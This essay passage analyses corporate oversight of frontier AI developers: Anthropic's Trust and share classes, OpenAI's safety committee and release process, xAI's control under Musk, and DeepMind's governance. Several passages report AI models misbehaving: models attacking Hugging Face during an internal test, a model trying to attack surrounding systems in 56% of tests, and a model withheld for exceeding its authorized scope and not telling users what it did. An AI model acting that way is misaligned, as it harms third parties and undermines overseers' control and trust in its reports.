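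After the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will become staggered. Directors will be divided into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year. Replacing a majority of a seven-member board would take two elections. KSL says that companies once commonly used this structure to resist hostile takeovers, and that large American companies have mostly moved to electing all directors every year. A staggered board is also one of the six provisions in Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell's entrenchment index.

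A staggered board would protect the directors from public investors, who would by then decide the general vote. This protection would matter much more if the Trust lost its power to elect most of the board, because until then investors could win at most three of the seven seats. Anthropic has planned for that possibility to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no duty to the mission came to hold the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

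By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, though a company's charter can change this. Unless Anthropic's charter exempts the Class T directors, the staggered board could therefore take away much of the Trust's power to remove them just as the founders' majority ends.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders, "with the employees", to overrule the Trust. This power would replace the earlier failsafe, which belonged to a supermajority of stockholders.

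The share classes fit Mowshowitz's reading. Class E has no economic rights and votes only on limited matters, so Anthropic must have had particular decisions in mind when it created the class, and changes to the Trust are an obvious candidate. But the prospectus cover does not list those matters or give the majority they require, and refers readers to a later description of the company's stock. Stokel-Walker gives a compatible but less specific account, writing that changing the structure takes "substantial agreement from a variety of parties".

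"Overrule" is also ambiguous. The founders and employees might be able to reverse a single decision, such as the removal of a director, or to rewrite the Trust's powers. Rewriting the powers would be much more serious, because it could prevent the trustees from ever making such a decision again.

Under Delaware law, a class of shares normally gets its own vote on a charter amendment that would damage its special rights. The Trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so it could normally block an amendment that took away its power to elect directors. The founders and employees could get around this veto only through an exception written into the Trust's terms in advance.

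The table compares Mowshowitz's reading with the earlier charter, whose thresholds AI Lab Watch published.

| | Earlier charter, from November 2025 | Since the listing, on Mowshowitz's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 85% overall, or separate votes of 75% of founders' stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of other voting preferred stock | The founders and employees together; his summary gives no percentage |
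| Can founders block it? | Yes in the separate votes; in the overall vote only if they hold more than 15% | Yes |
| Can employees block it? | Not as a separate group | Yes |
| Can outside investors block it? | Yes in the separate votes; in the overall vote only if they hold more than 15% | No |

A high threshold would protect the Trust considerably. If 85% of Class E votes had to favor a change, employees with slightly more than 15% could block it. If a simple majority were enough, a few early employees who had pledged a lot of stock might decide the vote. The earlier charter also required 75% of the directors to approve an amendment. On the new seven-member board, that would mean six votes, so any two of the three directors whom the Trust alone elects could block a change. If Anthropic dropped this requirement, the Trust would be much easier to overrule.

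The most important difference is who can overrule the Trust. The separate votes used to require investors' support, and investors might have used that power to stop trustees who cost them money. On Mowshowitz's reading, they can no longer overrule the Trust or protect it. The founders now need their own employees' support instead of the investors'.

Employees are in some ways better judges than investors, since they know more about the company and many of them joined because of its mission. Tying votes to charitable pledges also gives the most influence to people who have promised to give away a lot of money, although they may own other shares they intend to keep. But employees work for the founders, who can promote or dismiss them. In 2023, OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly sided with their chief executive against the board by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees may be able to side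 with the founders by voting, which would be less destructive for the company but easier for the founders to win. A secret ballot would let employees support the Trust without their managers or colleagues finding out.

### What the Trust gained, kept and lost

Trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, cited Anthropic's announcement of the new majority when discussing how much influence the Trust really had. The table compares the Trust's position under its earlier rules and after the listing.

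| Power | Before the listing | After the listing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | Three of five without the company's consent, under the 2023 design | Three of seven alone, and a fourth with the committee's consent | Partly lost |
| Removing directors | Any director it elected | Three alone; the fourth only with the committee's consent | Partly lost |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Only through the board | Only through the board, where its three sole choices are a minority | Harder to use |
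| Voting on general matters | None | None | Unchanged |
| Resisting outside investors | A stockholder supermajority could overrule it | Investors can't overrule it without the founders | Gained, if Mowshowitz is right |
| Resisting the founders | The founders needed other stockholders' support | The founders need employees' support | Probably weaker |

The lost seat matters more than anything the Trust gained. Under the 2023 design, the trustees could eventually replace a majority of directors without anyone's consent, so an executive who ignored them took a risk. The trustees now need either the nominating committee's consent or the vote of a director they didn't choose alone. This weakens oversight by the definition used here, because the Trust is less able to punish executives. Its three directors can still demand information, object in board meetings and resign publicly, and they need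 only one more vote to win.

The Trust should gain power once the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on, because no one else will have a guaranteed majority. The Class E shares will also disappear then, so founders and employees could no longer combine to overrule the trustees.

It has also filled some of the seats that were vacant for long periods before the listing. Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The trustees also include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. People at this stage of their careers have little obvious need for a job at Anthropic, so they should find it easier to disagree with its executives. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas noted that the founders helped select the first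 trustees. He thought this could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

Listing could also help the trustees. Gadinis thinks that investors' questions and the disclosures that securities law requires could be as powerful an incentive as the rest of the governance structure. A listed company must also report amendments to its charter, which answers part of an earlier complaint that Anthropic could have weakened the Trust without the public finding out for years.

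### Anthropic's case and the objections to it

Anthropic argues that the founders will protect the mission when markets would not. In the draft prospectus, it pointed out that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators, which could have made money, to save computing power for research and safety. It had also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Both decisions might have been harder to defend at a company whose shareholders could replace its directors.

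These examples show that the founders have sometimes given up revenue for safety or research, but Anthropic made both decisions before the Class F share existed, so they aren't evidence that the founders needed it. The argument for the share is stronger for future decisions, because Anthropic's early investors knowingly backed an unusual company, while anyone can buy its shares now. Some of the new shareholders will want faster growth and won't care much about the mission.

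The founders' votes also protect Anthropic from a takeover. Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter, which was so far above what advisers thought the company was worth that its directors had a duty to accept it, even if they distrusted him. A public benefit corporation's directors can consider more than the price. The Class F share adds another barrier, since a buyer who persuaded every other shareholder would still lose the vote. This is an advantage for a company that worries about authoritarian governments or criminals controlling advanced AI. However, the Trust already gave some protection against takeovers, because a merger normally also needs the board's approval.

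The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Musk alone. Seven people are less likely than one to act on a whim, and four of them would have to agree before they could vote the Class F share for a reckless plan. They also have similar amounts of money at stake, since each owns between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares by Financial Express's figures. But they left OpenAI together and have stayed united since, and two of them, the Amodeis, are siblings who need only two more votes to win. The founders' long friendship may help them resist outside pressure, but it also makes it harder for one of them to say that the chief executive is wrong.

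On the harshest reading, the founders used the listing to take power for themselves. Protos calls a group of seven "concerningly small" and notes that public shareholders have to take the founders' suitability on faith. The answer to those shareholders is that the company disclosed the terms and nobody has to buy the shares. The earlier investors' position is less clear, because their stock had once carried a separate vote on changes to the Trust and the right to fill a board seat. They may have accepted a weaker vote in return for shares they could sell. These arguments don't apply to people who never invested but could still be harmed if Anthropic released a dangerous model.

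A narrower objection is that the founders gained a check on the body that is supposed to oversee them. The original failsafe had a good purpose, which was to let someone correct the trustees' mistakes. But two founders are also Anthropic's most senior executives, and the Trust's most important task is to stop them if they go wrong, which is when they would have the greatest interest in overruling it.

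Requiring the employees' agreement reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic could have reduced it further by giving the failsafe to people who don't work for the founders, or by requiring a court or regulator to confirm that the trustees had departed from their purpose. The consent rule for the fourth seat is harder to defend as a failsafe, because the nominating committee can use it in an ordinary dispute without asking the employees or showing that the trustees have done anything wrong.

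## Safety committees: membership, authority and information

The voting rules at OpenAI and Anthropic determine who can replace the leaders, but most safety decisions concern a particular model and can't wait for a change of leadership. Both companies have board committees on safety. Such a committee needs the authority to stop a release and enough information to know when it should, and a company can increase one while reducing the other. For example, it might give directors a veto and then break up the team whose reports they relied on, or let them attend every safety meeting without giving them a say in the outcome.

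### From advice to authority at OpenAI

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, soon after it began training its next major model (OpenAI, 2024). Two leaders of its safety work had resigned earlier that month. One, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to TIME, and Altman conceded that the company had "a lot more to do".

Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist, the head of security and the head of Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first assignment was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, so Altman helped lead a review of practices he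 was responsible for.

After the review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed. The committee could now, "along with the full board", delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

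| | Members named | Authority | Main sources of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman, then Nakasone; five senior employees | Recommends measures to the board | The employees on the committee; outside security experts |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Can delay a release, along with the full board | Briefings from executives; regular contact with safety and security teams |
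| October 2025 | Kolter (chair); the California memorandum names no one else | Can require safety measures and halt a release | As before, plus the chair's access to OpenAI Group's board meetings |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | No announced change | As before, plus Christiano's observer seat on OpenAI Group's board |

The new committee had more authority but less direct access to information. The original committee had included people who ran the safety work and could answer questions immediately. After September 2024, the directors depended more on briefings from company leaders, who could leave out unfavorable results without saying anything false. OpenAI's earlier board had complained in 2023 that it couldn't rely on what Altman told it.

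The change was probably still an improvement. All five employees worked under Altman and would have had to contradict him while he sat on the same committee. They could also keep briefing the directors after leaving the committee. Christiano's arrival gave the committee a second AI researcher. If someone shows him and Kolter a weak safety test, they should be able to recognize it.

### Approving a release or halting it

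The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed made the SSC a committee of the Foundation, not of OpenAI Group. It confirms that the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do this even if a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so executives can't dismiss an objection on the basis of test results alone.

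The memorandum also commits OpenAI to a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. A right to approve releases and a power to halt them have opposite results when the committee does nothing. Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model on Friday, and by then the directors have read only half of the safety report. The model waits if its release needs their approval, but if they can only halt releases, it goes out unless they object before they have finished reading.

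Outsiders can't easily tell which of these describes the committee's real power. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the recapitalization, but the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's powers was apparently not public. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release the resolution. The attorney general knows more, because OpenAI must promptly provide the contract and any material amendments.

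The extent of the committee's power to intervene before a release is also unclear. The memorandum puts the committee in charge of overseeing safety in "model development and deployment", which covers training and internal testing, but it explicitly mentions halting only releases. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, when no release decision was due. The committee could probably have required safety measures for that test, since its power to require them isn't limited to releases, but it would first have had to know that the test was dangerous.

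Only the committee's chair has to stay off OpenAI Group's board. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all sit on it. If they still serve on the committee alongside Kolter and Christiano, directors with duties to both organizations hold three of its five votes. The rules clearly require them to consider only the mission in their committee work, but directors who discuss OpenAI Group's revenue at its board meetings may find it hard to ignore when they make committee decisions.

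### The right to information and staff

Kolter has the right to sit in on OpenAI Group's board meetings and to receive any additional information its directors get about AI safety and security. This is a strong right, but it covers only what reaches the board. If an engineer reports a failed test to a manager and the report goes no further, Kolter is no more likely to hear about it than the directors are.

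The committee can get around this by requiring reports and information from executives under OpenAI's release policy. The Foundation can also call on OpenAI Group's staff and resources, and the company can't end that arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. That right belongs to the Foundation as a whole, so the committee may need the Foundation's board to exercise it.

The committee also needs people who know what information to request. Not For Private Gain recommended giving it full-time staff and outside experts so that it would be "more than a rubber stamp", but as of September 2026 no such staff were publicly known.

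Even two or three people could make a considerable difference by reading the test logs, rerunning a few important evaluations and talking to the engineers who disagreed with the official conclusion. They could also follow a problem from week to week, while directors with other jobs might hear about it only at their next meeting. The cost would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Giving more people access to sensitive information is a stronger objection, but OpenAI already gives many employees such access.

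### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company decides whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union, but described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The April 2025 version has five main steps:

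1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reads the report and judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. It can ask for deeper tests first, such as trials by outside experts.
3. If the model has reached one of these levels, staff write a Safeguards Report on how OpenAI would prevent severe harm. The group can recommend releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
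4. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
5. The SSC can review the decision. The board can reverse it or order a different course.

The first four steps all take place under the chief executive. He or his delegate appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. OpenAI's leaders can also act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". One reasonable argument for this is that an internal panel able to delay a decision indefinitely would have a veto without being accountable for the consequences, as the chief executive clearly is. Still, the SSC and the board are the only checks in the process whose members the chief executive doesn't appoint.

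If the advisory group recommends another month of testing and Altman decides to release the model anyway, the SSC would want to know that more than almost anything else about the release. The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decision and reasoning, so the committee could ask for the record, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the committee that Altman has overruled the group. OpenAI could fix this by requiring the group's chair to notify Kolter whenever the final decision departs from the group's advice.

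Employees could also report it if they noticed that OpenAI had ignored the group. They can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, with some limits for sensitive information, and can report suspected violations of the policy. Unlike an automatic notice, this depends on someone being willing to take the risk of reporting.

The framework applies only to new frontier models and to updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. The advisory group settles unclear cases. If it decides that an update falls outside the framework, the SSC may never receive the reports it would normally review.

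The framework and the memorandum also differ on who can stop a release. Under the framework, the SSC reviews decisions and "the Board" can reverse them, but OpenAI wrote this text before the recapitalization gave OpenAI Group a separate board. The memorandum lets the SSC itself halt a release. Since the memorandum is a binding agreement and the framework is a company policy, the SSC shouldn't need either board's permission.

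### Who made the decisions of 2026

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of the training for Astra, an unreleased model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

Astra had not taken part in the attack, but on 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had a Critical level of cybersecurity capability. At that level, the framework requires strong safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical and concluded that its safeguards were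 sufficient for release.

That conclusion depended on judgment as well as test scores. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other safeguards, such as conversation monitoring and limits on who can use the most advanced features, might still stop the remaining 8.5%. Someone had to decide whether all these safeguards were good enough for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software.

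OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the systems around them instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, which OpenAI ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model might behave differently in situations unlike the tests. A committee with its own technical staff could have asked for different tests before accepting the result.

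It isn't clear who decided that Astra was ready. *Path to Astra* attributes the pause, the restart and the judgment about safeguards to "we", and mentions neither the SSC nor the board. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate would have made the release decision on the advisory group's recommendation. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the SSC insisted on some of the delays, approved what management proposed, or only received a briefing.

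The same uncertainty applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September not to release to the public. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily on difficult tasks. In that statement, Jain did not mention a committee. If management withheld the model on its own initiative, the decision is good evidence of management's caution but not of whether the SSC could have forced it to withhold the model.

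Companies rarely publish what happens in board committees, so silence isn't evidence that the committee did nothing. Kolter has testified that the SSC twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, which is better evidence of its influence than any of OpenAI's announcements about Astra. But a formal request is weaker than an order to halt a release, and knowing how OpenAI responded would help show whether the committee needs to give orders at all.

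The committee's role before the Hugging Face attack matters at least as much as its role afterward. No public evidence shows that any director heard about the warning signs that staff noticed in June. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons to strengthen the company's monitoring and containment. Better monitoring would help engineers notice a dangerous test sooner, but when the SSC finds out depends on when the engineers have to tell it.

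Who makes a safety decision also affects which considerations are allowed. As the memorandum describes it, the duty to consider only the mission applies to OpenAI Group's directors and to members of the SSC. The description doesn't mention executives. Altman is both a director and the chief executive, but he can delegate a release decision to someone who is not a director. If that person gave some weight to a competitor's launch date, a breach would be harder to show than if the SSC had done the same.

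In 2025, Not For Private Gain suggested that the attorneys general require the SSC to document its decisions when it made them, with evidence that it had considered only the mission. These records would be useful even if they weren't public, because a regulator could compare them with release dates to find out whether the committee had reviewed a model before management committed to a launch or approved it afterward.

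### Where OpenAI's safety teams went

The SSC relies on OpenAI's employees for nearly all its technical information, so changes to their teams can affect its work even when its formal powers stay the same. OpenAI has reorganized these teams several times since 2024. After Leike and Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team they had led, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research. In October 2024, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI would divide his AGI Readiness team among other groups.

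Between those two changes, the company reorganized its research, safety and policy teams. In its September 2024 announcement, it said it had done so to strengthen collaboration. This may well be true, since safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can find problems earlier and are more likely to get them fixed. But they may also end up reporting to a manager whose main goal is to finish the model on time.

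The 2026 breakup of the Preparedness team is the most important restructuring for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because that team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The change came weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

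A specialist in each subject may well do better than a general team, but specialists can miss risks that cross subjects. For example, a model might be only moderately good at hacking but unusually willing to ignore its instructions. The cyber specialist could judge its hacking skills acceptable, and whoever tests its obedience could judge its lapses minor, even though the combination is dangerous. According to The Next Web, no single team now has a complete view of the risks.

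The Safety Advisory Group can still combine the separate assessments, so the breakup doesn't necessarily leave a gap in the release process. But it leaves fewer people who could give the SSC a complete account independently of that group. The head of Preparedness was a member of the SSC in May 2024, but by late 2026, when the SSC had much more authority, the Preparedness team no longer existed.

OpenAI has also lost senior safety staff. In July 2026 it announced that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave on the 24th (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). The announcement came before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. Several former employees had already moved to Anthropic, as Leike did in 2024. A departure alone doesn't show that oversight has weakened, since people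 change jobs for many reasons, but it can deprive the committee of someone who knew the company's systems well and was willing to speak frankly.

### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board committee on safety and risk has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL. Neither works for Anthropic, so its chief executive is not on the committee, unlike Altman, who sat on the first SSC. The Trust also seems to have appointed both men to the board. Its four appointees are almost certainly Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, judging by the list of directors that Anthropic published when the Trust's appointees became a majority.

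This gives the trustees some influence over the committee, since they could replace a member who ignored safety problems. If that member held the shared seat, however, the trustees would need the nominating committee's consent.

Narasimhan runs a drug company that can't sell a new medicine until regulators approve it, so he knows how formal safety reviews work, though from the side of the company under review. Liddell has government experience. Neither is an AI researcher, so they would need more help than Kolter and Christiano would to judge whether a test of a model's hacking abilities was sound.

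The committee's powers are less clear than its membership. KSL's account doesn't mention any authority to delay a release, though the board may have delegated some. Anthropic has no counterpart to the California memorandum, so the board could narrow the committee's powers by an ordinary vote unless Anthropic's charter or its contracts with the Trust protect the committee.

Anthropic has at times said that its board has final responsibility for approving new frontier models. If that is still the practice, the full board matters more than the committee, and an advisory committee could be adequate. But Anthropic could change a practice more easily than a rule, and Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who spoke to Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit mandate for the board to make these decisions.

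### Who can rewrite the safety policy

Executives can also avoid a conflict with an oversight body by changing the policy it enforces. Directors have an obvious reason to object when a model fails a test the policy requires. If the company has already dropped the test, they have to argue from their own judgment, often against people who know more about the technology.

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the SSC would approve the company's new safety framework. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, however, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the same procedure as a release. The chief executive or his delegate therefore decides, and the SSC can review the decision afterward. The committee may still approve changes in practice, and its approval right under the memorandum could well cover them, but the framework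 doesn't require its consent.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It was still preparing the new version on 18 August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Eleven days earlier, it had announced that Astra might already have reached that level. The people rewriting the rules for Critical models therefore knew which model they would affect first and how much a strict rule might cost the company.

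The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The SSC's power to halt a release is a useful defense against misuse of this exception, because the SSC can use it even when the thresholds allow the release and even after executives loosen the company's standards.

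Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. The first version dates from September 2023 (Anthropic, 2025). The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

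Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, so the trustees had no vote. Their influence depended mainly on the directors they had chosen, who were not yet a majority. Before Liddell joined that month, the two Amodeis and Razavi could have outvoted the other two directors, Kreps and Hastings. With Liddell on the board, the vote could have tied three to three, which would normally have defeated the proposal.

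The Trust had been entitled to elect a majority of the board since November 2024. If it had filled its third seat on the five-seat board with a new director, the Amodeis and Razavi could not all have been on the board, and changing the policy would have required the vote of at least one director the trustees had chosen. The outcome might still have been the same, since the trustees and their directors may have agreed with the change, and there are good arguments for it.

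The best argument is that a pause by one company might not make anyone safer. If Anthropic stopped while its competitors continued, a less careful developer could take the lead, and Anthropic would have less money and influence to promote safety. A company also gains little from a promise it expects to break under pressure. Stating in advance when it would and wouldn't stop may be more honest.

The main argument against the change is that Anthropic is most likely to feel pressure to cut corners when it is behind or only slightly ahead, which is when the new policy no longer commits it to pausing. Executives also have some freedom to decide what counts as a significant lead. They can't know exactly how advanced their competitors' unreleased models are, and they have an interest in believing that the race is close. A director who wanted a pause would now also have to show that Anthropic had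 a significant lead, rather than only that its safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic's directors can order executives to postpone a training run without dismissing anyone, and they don't need a promise in the company's scaling policy to do so. The old promise made such an order easier to justify, because the directors would only have been holding the company to its own word. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's listing, argues that very little could now make the company delay its next training run. It correctly distinguishes a board's power to dismiss a chief executive from a decision to delay, but it understates what a board can do.

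## Developers with one controlling owner or parent: xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

If Meta's board ordered Mark Zuckerberg to delay a model, he could replace the directors on his own instead of obeying them. Elon Musk could do the same at SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, but neither Sam Altman at OpenAI nor Dario Amodei at Anthropic could do so alone. Google DeepMind's leaders answer to their parent company, Alphabet, which can overrule them on anything. None of these three developers has a counterpart to the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Trust, so they have much less independent oversight that a restructuring could weaken.

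### xAI's public benefit status

Musk started xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to the state's business registry (SilverFlume, *Filing History*, 2023). He set it up as a public benefit corporation whose purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

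xAI gave up this status in May 2024 without announcing it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* traces the repeal to state records, which anyone could have looked up but hardly anyone did. A year later, Musk's lawyer still called xAI a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) listed it as one alongside Anthropic. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology eventually found the filing, according to Dailymotion's summary of a CNBC report.

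Musk was suing OpenAI over its mission when xAI dropped its own public purpose. The practical loss was probably small, because xAI's public benefit status had required directors to consider the public but had not created any body that could check Musk. CNBC also reported that xAI had never published the impact reports expected of it. xAI's failure to announce the change may have mattered more than the change itself, since outsiders still believed for at least a year that the duty existed.

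A company normally needs its shareholders' approval to change its articles in this way, so xAI's investors may well have agreed to the change. Nobody outside the company had a vote or was notified.

### From xAI to SpaceX

xAI bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk ran all three companies, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its preliminary prospectus, accounts for both mergers as deals between businesses "under common control". An independent buyer might have asked for changes in how xAI was governed, but Musk was on both sides of each deal.

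The second merger had plausible business reasons. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that SpaceX planned to build data centers in orbit. xAI also needed money. The part of SpaceX that contains xAI and X lost about $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion and accounted for roughly three-fifths of the combined company's capital spending. Starlink, SpaceX's profitable satellite internet business, could help cover these costs.

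Still, the merger put Grok under directors who also oversee rockets and satellites. A safety problem might have taken up most of a meeting of xAI's own board, but these directors also have to spend time on launch failures and spectrum licenses.

### Musk's control after the listing

SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. Its Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each, and its Class B shares have ten. According to the prospectus, Musk would hold 82.3% of the votes if the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares, and SpaceX (2026) reported that they did.

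The listing slightly reduced Musk's voting power, from 85.1% to 84.4%, counting the stock options he could exercise. But the charter that took effect with the listing gives him much stronger protection than this voting power alone would. As long as a single Class B share exists, Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up (five on a board of eight). All shareholders elect the rest, and Musk controls that vote too.

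Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds more than 90% of them. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which a group of investors objected that he can be dismissed only if he votes against himself. Founders with extra votes can usually get their way in the end, but Wang and Binnie report that boards at such companies typically keep the formal power to remove the chief executive. SpaceX's directors lack that power, so they couldn't legally do what OpenAI's board did in 2023, when it dismissed Altman for four days.

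Musk could replace the whole board in an afternoon, because the charter lets shareholders act by signing a written consent, without a meeting or advance notice.

He could also keep this power after selling most of his stock. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so Musk's sales would shrink the class as well as his own holding. According to the share counts in the prospectus, other people own between about 380 million and 480 million Class B shares. If they kept them all, Musk could control the class by holding slightly more Class B shares than they do, which would be less than 4% of all SpaceX shares. He would then lose his majority of the general vote, but he could still choose most of the directors and block his own removal. This would be an extreme case of Bebchuk and Kastiel's concern about founders who sell their shares but keep control.

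Shareholders who object have few other options. To sue directors on the company's behalf, they need 3% of the shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at the expected offering price. They can't bring class actions or get a jury trial. To win against a director, they must generally prove something as serious as fraud or intentional misconduct.

Most shareholder proposals face the same 3% threshold. The proposer must also have held the shares for six months and must ask the holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so none of them can meet the 67% condition without asking him.

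Musk's votes make SpaceX a controlled company, just as the Trust's votes make Anthropic one. SpaceX uses the exemption for controlled companies to go without fully independent pay and nominating committees.

Many investors consider all this an advantage because they trust Musk's judgment more than any board's. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that they should still be concerned. One good reason is that the person best able to increase a company's value may still take too much of it. In 2025, xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla, which Musk runs and owns about a fifth of. SpaceX's audit committee is supposed to review such deals, but Musk can replace its members.

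People who don't own SpaceX shares have a different concern, which is that no one inside the company could formally overrule Musk if he decided to release a dangerous model. His engineers could resign or refuse to help, and regulators and courts could intervene, but none of these checks is part of SpaceX's own governance.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for $600 million in January 2014, according to *DeepMind and Google*. Google promised an ethics board as part of the deal. The Guardian asked several times who was on the board, what it discussed and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the board had convened but was "an internal board" whose discussions were confidential.

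Most board committees also meet in private, but a listed company normally names their members and describes their powers. DeepMind did neither for the ethics board, and outsiders would have had no way to find out if Google had ignored the board or stopped consulting it.

DeepMind's leaders also sought a legal structure that would make them more independent of Google. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a form used by nonprofits, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. They thought AI as powerful as they hoped to build "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity", in the words of a press report quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. Google replied that this made no sense after it had invested so much money in the laboratory.

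Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told staff on a video call, and the public learned of it from the press. He added that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Fudzilla (2021). Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, was a member, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join. Such a board can catch mistakes and give researchers somewhere to raise concerns. But its members work for the company whose projects they review, and Alphabet can change the board's membership or powers without anyone else's approval.

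DeepMind has since moved closer to its parent. It was already providing research services to other Alphabet companies in 2021, according to its accounts (DeepMind, 2022). In 2023 Google merged it with another AI group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. By 2025 the new organization had two internal councils, both run by executives. Ibrahim co-chaired the one for responsibility and safety, and co-founder Shane Legg led the one for the risks of artificial general intelligence.

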